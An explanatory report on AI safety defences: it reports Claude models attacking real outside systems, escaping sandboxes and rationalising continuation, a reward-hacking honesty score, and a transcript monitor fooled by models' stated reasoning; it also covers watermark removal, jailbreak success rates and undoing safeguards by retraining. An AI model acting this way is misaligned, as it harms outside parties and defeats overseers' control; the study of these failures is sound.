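In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its fuller assessment in September and now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task.

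Researchers reached this view by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This is good evidence against an innocent mistake, because the same model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

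Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. In the unaltered transcript, it continued to interact with the company's system in about 69% of restarts. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. A firm instruction from the person running the test reduced the rate to zero. Training had evidently taught Opus 4.7 to respect a prohibition but not to check whether it had permission.

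The missing filters would probably have prevented the damage. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's cybersecurity filters on the three July incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards was less reliable. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A defence that reads a model's explanations can therefore fail for the same reason as the model.

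### What went wrong in training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies flawed practice tasks as a disproportionately large source of bad behaviour. Some tasks allowed cheating, and others required it. While training the earlier Mythos Preview, the company found that the model was collecting a reward for honesty by adding piles of disclaimers, and the company discarded three days of training. In April, it paused changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks.

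To test the effect of flawed tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. It then tested this model and eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the model host Hugging Face. The model trained on flawed tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did. This shows that heavy exposure to flawed tasks can cause such behaviour, but not that a smaller number of them caused the real incidents. Biased reasoning did not become more common as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

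The evidence is clearer for a decision Anthropic made late in the process. The company had developed practice tasks that teach a model to respect limits. For example, something legitimately prevents the model from finishing its work, and it is rewarded only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there were signs that the tasks made models lazier. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

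In a later experiment that supports this conclusion, researchers continued training the same half-trained model on a larger set of these tasks, then scored it for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 as released. So an early form of the defence existed, and the company left it out partly because the model was more pleasant to use without it.

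Some developers also try to teach models the reasons for rules. In 2024, OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment", in which it trained models on the text of its safety rules and had them reason about the rules before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "alignment values training". Developers hope that a model that has learned a rule's purpose will apply the rule to situations that no training example covered. The reward gap in the formula would then stay wide even for unusual prompts.

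The incidents suggest that relying on reasoning carries a risk, because a model that can reason from a rule's purpose can also argue for an exception. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reasoned that publishing a package to a software registry was not really an attack on the registry. The tasks that reduced biased reasoning reward a model for stopping, whatever reasons it gives, so their success does not show whether teaching a model the reasons for rules works.

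### What improved in later models

Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation and counted how often models took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. It also gave the models other technical tasks that required probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are the newest models in the table.

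| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. They also did better than the older models on sandbox escapes, and Mythos 5.1 made no attempts. But in the hacking exercise, they took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Much of the apparent progress therefore comes from comparing them with an unusually bad model.

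These rates come from tests in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. The newest models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Recognising the test seems to have made these models behave worse, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better under test, so the figures may exaggerate the danger. But Mythos 5 had also written that its setting was simulated when it attacked real systems.

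OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how easily a trained refusal can disappear and return. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with its external biology filters switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, unlike previous models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with all their production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the complete system would not have revealed that the model itself rarely refused.

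## What can watermarks and provenance records prove, and what do they leave untouched?

Watermarks and provenance records help people find out where an existing answer came from, whereas filters and alignment training are meant to stop harmful answers. A watermark or provenance record can provide good evidence that a particular company's AI system processed a text or picture, but the evidence is weaker when the passage is short or someone has edited it.

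### How a green-list watermark works

A language model chooses each word or word fragment from many candidates with different probabilities. The "green list" method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) shifts these probabilities slightly, in four steps.

1. A secret key and the preceding word split the vocabulary into green and red words in a way that looks random. The green words make up a share γ of the vocabulary.
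2. The model raises its scores for all green words by a fixed amount δ, which multiplies their weight relative to the red words by e^δ.
3. The model picks a word as usual, and the next word gets a new split.
4. To check a text later, someone with the key recreates each split and counts the green words. This doesn't require the model.

If g of the T words are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

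The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose T is 200, γ is 0.5 and the text has 140 green words. Chance would give about 100, so z is 40 / 7.07, or 5.7. An unmarked text would score this high only about once in 100 million times. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag this text, but it would also wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

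If someone replaces half the words at random, the 100 remaining original words include about 70 green ones, but the 100 new words include only about 50. The expected green count falls to 120 and z to 2.8, below the threshold. This calculation assumes a single green list for the whole text. If each list depends on the preceding word, a word keeps its mark only when neither it nor the word before it has changed. About 50 words then keep their marks, which gives an expected green count of 110 and a z of 1.4.

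Longer texts survive more editing. With 60% green words, as after the rewriting in the simpler example, z reaches 4 at 400 words.

A watermark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. With δ = 2, the weight of each green word is multiplied by 7.4. If green and red words were equally likely, the probability of a green word would rise from 50% to 88%. But if a single red word had a probability of 99.9%, because it completes a name or a line of code, its probability would fall only to 99.3%. Short factual answers and code therefore carry little of the watermark.

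### Watermarks in current chatbots

Newer methods use the key only where the model would otherwise use a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The key and the preceding few words determine which the model picks, but the choice still looks random to anyone without the key.

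Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google has run in its Gemini products since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how it works. The model draws several candidate words according to their probabilities, the key gives each candidate a number, and a knockout tournament favours candidates with higher numbers. The detector recalculates the numbers for the finished text and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce. OpenAI's textGrain combines the green list with another method of replacing random numbers, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

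Users complained that Claude's watermark would make its writing and code worse. Nobody outside Anthropic can switch it off to compare, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark changed the measured quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. The share of correct programs fell by about three percentage points for one model and did not measurably fall for the other.

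Detection was less impressive. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that detectors caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The textGrain figures come from *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), and the last row comes from *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Watermark | Text | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, two open-weight models | 200 tokens of prose | 39% |
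| SynthID-Text, two open-weight models | 400 tokens of prose | 56–59% |
| textGrain | 200 tokens | about 80% |
| textGrain | After a quarter of the words change | 17% |
| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 1,000 tokens | 98% |

The rows show how much detection depends on text length, but they don't show that textGrain is better than SynthID-Text, because they come from different models and settings. On code, the SynthID-Text detector that Nemecek and colleagues used did little better than guessing, and more than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

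The steep fall for textGrain probably occurs because each choice depends on the four preceding tokens, a design that Dao and colleagues say it shares with SynthID-Text. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, a token and its four predecessors all survive only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Real edits tend to cluster, which would leave more of the mark intact.

### False alarms

Suppose a university checks 10,000 short answers, of which 1,000 come from a model with a watermark. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 800 model-written answers and 90 student-written ones. If students changed a quarter of the words in every model-written answer and detection fell to 17%, the detector would flag only 170 of those answers and the same 90 student-written ones. More than a third of the accusations would then be false.

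The 1% false alarm rate may itself be an underestimate. For many watermarks, the guaranteed rate is an average over all possible keys, but a company normally uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human writing and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average would be 1%, but a company using one of those other keys would have a rate of 10%. A key can have a high rate because its green lists happen to include many common pairs of words.

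Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each watermark on unmarked texts and images. For the original green-list method, up to 15% of keys had a false alarm rate above 1.5%, depending on the kind of text. For their reconstruction of textGrain, at most 4.5% of keys exceeded that rate.

The trained detector for SynthID-Text has no formula for its false alarm rate, so the developer has to set the threshold using samples of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used ordinary web pages, the detector worked properly on similar pages, but with the average key it wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code. They suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but cannot confirm it. A company could avoid much of the problem by using code samples to set a separate threshold for code. Still, the result shows the risk of relying on a detector for a kind of text on which nobody has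 tested it.

For watermarks with a guaranteed average false alarm rate across keys, they recommend a much stricter threshold. If a detector wrongly flags only 0.0025% of texts on average, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a false alarm rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average above 0.0025% (0.5% × 0.5%). The chance of either drawing one of these bad keys or wrongly flagging a text with a good one is then at most 1%. In their tests, the stricter threshold eliminated the bad keys and, for most methods, reduced detection only slightly on texts of 1,000 tokens, but it made short passages much harder to detect. It cannot fix the trained SynthID-Text detector, which lacks the guaranteed average that the calculation needs.

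*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a test of three text watermarks, contains a similar caution. One of the three, SynthID-Text, can return a verdict of "uncertain", which seems sensible for evidence that varies so much with text length and editing.

### Images, sound and signed records

A picture has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph does. Many image generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture in stages. The Tree-Ring method hides a pattern in the starting noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to recover it. Stable Signature alters the last part of the generator so that every picture it makes contains the same string of bits, which a trained program can read. VideoSeal uses one trained program to add a string of bits to a picture and another to read it. Audio watermarks change the sound in ways that listeners are not supposed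 to notice.

The test for a string of bits resembles the test for green words. An unmarked picture should match each bit about half the time by chance. With a hypothetical 32-bit string, about one unmarked picture in 18,000 would match at least 27 bits. Real pictures can depart from these odds because many look alike. Dao and colleagues found that up to 12% of Stable Signature's keys had false alarm rates above 1.5% when the promised rate was 1%.

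The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, puts it in a record with details such as the tool used, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the content or the record, the check fails. A valid record shows who signed it and that nobody has changed the signed content since. It cannot show that the scene was real, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen.

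The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, screenshots, resizing and format changes can remove or break it. The company therefore added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA records, and extended it to audio in July. The watermark is more likely than the record to survive a screenshot, but it holds less information. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

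A mark that survives the upload helps viewers only if the platform looks for it and displays a label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of AI pictures start with a mark, half of those marks survive the upload, and the platform displays a label for half of the surviving marks. Viewers would see a label on 15% of AI pictures. OpenAI hopes that platforms will read and pass on its provenance records, but gives no figure for how often they do.

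Many tools never add a mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but that many image tools have little incentive to join.

### Detectors that need no mark

Programs such as GPTZero and Pangram are classifiers that look for signs of AI writing in any text. They do not need the AI company's cooperation, so they can also examine text from models without a watermark.

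They also have the usual weaknesses of a classifier. Dao and colleagues point out that they have no guaranteed false alarm rate, and that their accuracy on a test set may not carry over to other kinds of writing. According to their developers, GPTZero raises false alarms most often on short documents, and Pangram 4 flags some human-written peer reviews that an AI system has polished. Earlier detectors flagged essays by non-native English speakers far more often than those by native speakers. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy.

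The finding about non-native speakers does not apply directly to watermarks, which depend on a key rather than writing style. But a person who relies on a chatbot to correct or translate their English may end up with watermarked text. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reports that in 2024 OpenAI held back a text watermark it had already developed, partly for this reason and partly because the mark was easy to remove.

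### Can someone always remove a watermark?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that attackers can remove any watermark without making the answer worse if they can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt. They must also be able to make small random changes that fairly often preserve quality and that, with enough repetition, can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

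The attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps it if the answer is still good enough, and repeats. This works because a detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of all good answers. After enough changes, the attacker's text is close to a random choice from the good answers, so the detector will probably not flag it. The attacker doesn't need the key or even to know which watermark the company uses.

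Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks with Llama-2, an older open-weight model. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 rated the changed texts only slightly worse than the originals.

How much the theorem matters depends on whether its assumptions hold. The assumption that an attacker can judge quality becomes easier to meet as AI models improve, and a model can often recognise a good answer that it could not have written. The assumption about small changes is more doubtful for answers in which every part depends on the others, such as a long computer program, because most small changes would break them. But if a prompt allows only one good answer, that answer could not have carried a watermark either. The attack also aims to preserve an answer's quality, not its meaning, which would satisfy a student who needs any essay of the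 same standard but might not satisfy someone who needs one exact text.

In practice, removing a watermark is often much simpler. Nemecek and colleagues report that text watermarks usually survive light editing, but that paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens them and translation removes them. Better designs may help. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) reports a detection rate under removal attacks 58% higher than the best existing method's, although the new method's developers ran these tests themselves.

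Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark that survives only copying and small edits can still make misinformation and cheating less convenient, and can help developers keep AI text out of training data. Many people never try to remove a mark. Suppose users post 90% of AI pictures unaltered, and a platform detects 95% of those but none of the rest. It would still find about 86% of the pictures, enough to label ordinary posts or estimate how much AI content the platform carries. Detection would do much less against fraud, because professional fraudsters are likely to alter their pictures.

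People can also misuse a mark by putting it on genuine material. A C2PA signature is hard to forge without the signing key, and forging a watermark requires learning something about the pattern the key produces. The simplest way to get a misleading mark is to run genuine material through a tool that marks its output. Claude's translation of a real document carries a watermark, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a picture's provenance record may show only that someone processed the file with Claude. A politician could point to such a mark and dismiss a genuine document as AI-generated.

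### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code, which the Commission published on 10 June, explains how companies can meet the requirement. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had done so by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

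The law has changed what companies do. OpenAI began marking text in October 2026, after holding back an earlier watermark. This supports the explanation that some defences are missing because companies lack sufficient reason to use them, although OpenAI also had doubts about fairness and effectiveness. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

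Coverage varies even among companies that comply. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI applies the textGrain watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU and lets business customers who use its models through an API (a direct software connection) opt in worldwide, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). ChatGPT might therefore mark an answer in Paris but not the same answer in New York.

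By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including many released before August. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

The duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated is much narrower than the duty to add a hidden mark. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty to tell readers generally applies only to text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. A separate part of the rules requires labels on deepfakes.

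Few people can use the text detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some other groups, but not to the general public, so a student whose university flags an essay may be unable to repeat the test. Nemecek and colleagues say that people can dispute a result only with tools from the company that produced it. They call for independent audits and published error rates.

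Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company marks its text at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined Claude Fable 5.1 without the secret key. A published test found no watermark in any of ten initial configurations, although Anthropic says the model's text carries one. A redesigned test found an unusual pattern in the model's word choices, which was absent from two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, with refusals concentrated in some of the conditions being compared, so the planned analysis was inconclusive. An open-weight model with no watermark also showed a pattern of about the same size. A regulator would therefore need access to the company's detector or its records to be sure.

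### Effects on refusals and truthfulness

A watermark changes how a model chooses its words, which can affect whether it refuses a request. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) compared seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters with and without two watermarks, the green list and a method that replaces random numbers.

Both watermarks made answers less truthful, and the green list had the larger effect. Phi-3-Mini refused many more harmless requests, with reported increases of 14.2% for the green list and 43.5% for the random-number method. It also gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it had become more reluctant to answer. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers, with increases of 1.2% for the green list and 3.9% for the random-number method.

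These effects are surprising for the random-number method, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all keys. A company's use of a single key may explain them. The key and the preceding words determine each choice, and at the start of an answer the preceding words may be the same for every prompt, because they belong to the marker that opens the model's turn. Some keys could therefore make the same first word more likely in thousands of answers. Safety training mostly affects the first words, so this could shift many answers towards or away from a refusal.

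Verma and colleagues propose generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. This largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without making the watermark harder to detect, but it requires generating up to four times as much text. With the random-number method, the model would produce the same answer every time, so the researchers had to add some randomness and give up the guarantee that watermarking leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged.

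The tested models are small and now old, and the study did not cover SynthID-Text or textGrain. Anthropic reports that it found no effect on the content of Claude's answers in internal tests, but nobody outside the company has compared answers with and without the watermark. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, pointed out that such side effects could be a problem for the EU AI Act. Companies could reduce this risk by running their safety tests with the watermark on and the same key as in the released product.

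### Origin, truth and harm

A mark can help show whether an AI system made or processed something, but not whether the content is true or hurts anyone.

| Example | Did AI make it? | Is it true? | Does it hurt someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's translation of an accurate flood warning | Yes | Yes | No, it may save lives |
| Generated video of a politician's invented confession | Yes | No | Yes |
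| Real photograph of an old riot with today's date | No | The date is false | Possibly |
| Labelled sexual deepfake of a colleague | Yes | No, and the label makes this clear | Yes |
| Cloned voice of a relative asking for money | Yes | No | Yes, if the victim pays |

A perfect label would describe the flood warning and the invented confession in the same way. It would not apply to the old photograph, since no AI system was involved. It might stop viewers from believing the sexual deepfake was real, but the colleague would still be humiliated. The victim on the phone may have to decide before anyone can run a detector, so checks on the payment or the caller's identity may be more useful.

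The absence of a label proves nothing, but people may treat it as a sign that something is real. Suppose half of all pictures on a platform are AI-generated and 40% of those carry a label. An unlabelled picture would still have a 37.5% chance of being AI-generated. If 95% of the AI-generated pictures were labelled, that chance would fall to about 5%, and viewers would have good reason to trust most unlabelled pictures. A fraudster who removed the label would then benefit from that trust.

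## What happens to the defences when a model's weights are public?

The software that picks each word of a language model's output also adds the text watermark. Anyone who downloads the weights can use different software, so a fraudster running the model on a private computer can produce text without a watermark. The same approach bypasses most other defences.

| Defence | What happens after a download |
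|---|---|
| Choice of training data | It still limits what the model knows, but users can supply the missing material |
| Alignment training | It lasts until someone trains the model further |
| Request and answer filters | They are gone unless whoever runs the model installs new ones |
| Account monitoring and bans | They are gone, because users need no account with the developer |
| Watermarks and provenance records | Most are gone; a watermark built into an image generator's weights lasts until someone alters them |
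| Later repairs | They do not reach existing copies |

The developer can also no longer withdraw the model, because other people have copies on their own computers. By contrast, when Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic could suspend the model for every user.

The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3, built by the Chinese AI company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. Many people therefore use such models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts. However, a customer banned by one host can move to another or rent the hardware to run the model.

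### How further training undoes alignment training

In an earlier example, alignment training multiplied the ratio of harmful to harmless answers by exp(−10), which reduced harmful answers from 20% to about 11 in a million. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. If this training multiplied the ratio by exp(10), harmful answers would return to 20%, and more training would raise the share further. People use similar training to make image models produce sexual content.

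Removing safeguards by retraining takes far less work than the original training because the model still has the relevant knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that retraining can consistently undo, within several hundred steps, even techniques designed to resist it. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. Retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident, for instance when a business adapts a model to its own documents.

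Some companies let customers retrain closed models without giving them the weights. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that retraining could remove safeguards from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro as well as from an open DeepSeek model. These models are now old. A company offering retraining can inspect the examples a customer submits or stop offering the service, but it has neither option once a model's weights are public.

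### Tests of built-in safeguards

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three kinds of jailbreak that require little skill.

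| Type of jailbreak | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Supplied opening for the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across domains. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas disguised requests sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy in tests.

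The published account omits the number of prompts and the grading method, and a successful jailbreak does not show that anyone could use the answer to carry out an attack. The researchers also used DeepSeek's official API and did not change the weights. Their results therefore show how weak the safeguards were before anyone altered the model, in a service where DeepSeek could have added filters. DeepSeek can still fix that service, but the public jailbreak will keep working on copies people have already downloaded.

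Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, although Google keeps Gemini's weights private.

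In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested another open model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with FAR.AI's findings on DeepSeek.

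### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If retraining is easy because the knowledge is still in the model, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

They used two filters. The first was a quick search for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which let through any document containing fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to keep. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, between 8% and 9% of the total.

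The researchers had difficulty measuring a model's lack of knowledge. They started with a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

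The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, more than ten times what the best earlier methods achieved. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

Still, 10,000 steps of retraining is not much for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor. Good training text may be a bigger obstacle. The collection used in the attack and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

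The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. The researchers also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. The study therefore did not measure the loss of useful knowledge for virologists, who would bear much of it. It also used small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on answering factual questions rather than planning or carrying out a project.

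Another weakness of filtering is that a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. This matters most for AI agents that can search the web. But if the dangerous text is easy to find, the user could read it without the model, so the model would help mainly by explaining and combining what it found.

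The method also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can remove it, whereas a model can be abusive without any specialised knowledge. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

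### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the training data but makes it harder to use. In circuit breaking, the developer changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Training keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. For harmful text, it pushes the activations towards being at right angles to their original values. Two lists are at right angles when multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3), where 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The change is meant to scramble the information the model would need to continue the harmful text.

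Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's activations to bring out harmful behaviour and train it to behave well anyway. A related method, TAR, simulates retraining attacks during training. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier research had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

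Circuit breaking had only a small effect on the model's general ability, but retraining the model, even on Wikipedia text, quickly undid the defence. Its strengths and weaknesses largely complement those of data filtering.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on relevant biology text | Resists for 10,000 steps | Fails early | Resists, perhaps slightly better |
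| Passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Retraining, then a passage in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The resistance in the middle row also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. The passages were abstracts of published biology papers, so a model that cannot answer questions about them would be little help to a researcher trying to understand such papers. The last row matters most for open weights, because someone who can retrain a model can also give it documents to read.

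### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from a leading model's training data before publishing the weights. The company also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

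| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

This isn't a fair test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably retained whatever the base had learned about hacking. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Finding a flaw in order to fix it is part of an attacker's work too, and removing that skill would spoil the product. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The cuts evidently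 left it a strong programmer, but only a comparison with the uncut version on the same test would show how much they reduced its programming ability.

Outside tests suggest that the remaining ability is considerable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack simulated corporate networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that a successful attack cost about $42 and that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. AISI therefore did not have to jailbreak or retrain the model.

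### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let people use AI in ways that a company's online service may not allow. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a developer can adapt a model to a language with few speakers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but these are real benefits that a closed service could not easily provide.

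Researchers also need models they can inspect and change. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs so that others could study how removing training data affects a model, and Nemecek and colleagues needed open models for their watermark comparison. But developers usually publish less than the word "open" suggests, which limits outside scrutiny. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore can't easily check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous material.

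Open models also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help people secure their systems. With an open model, a small company can search its own software for flaws without applying to the developer of a closed model for special access.

Much of the disagreement is about the most capable models. The cassava program fits on a phone and is of no use to a hacker, so restrictions on frontier models need not affect it. But limiting open release to weaker models would disadvantage a hospital or security team that wants the best model available. It could also hinder safety researchers, who may learn less from small models if large ones behave differently.

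### What one more release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. If attackers can already get the same help from another model or a search engine, publishing one more model adds little risk. Asking about marginal risk is more useful than asking whether someone could misuse the model, because almost any model can be misused.

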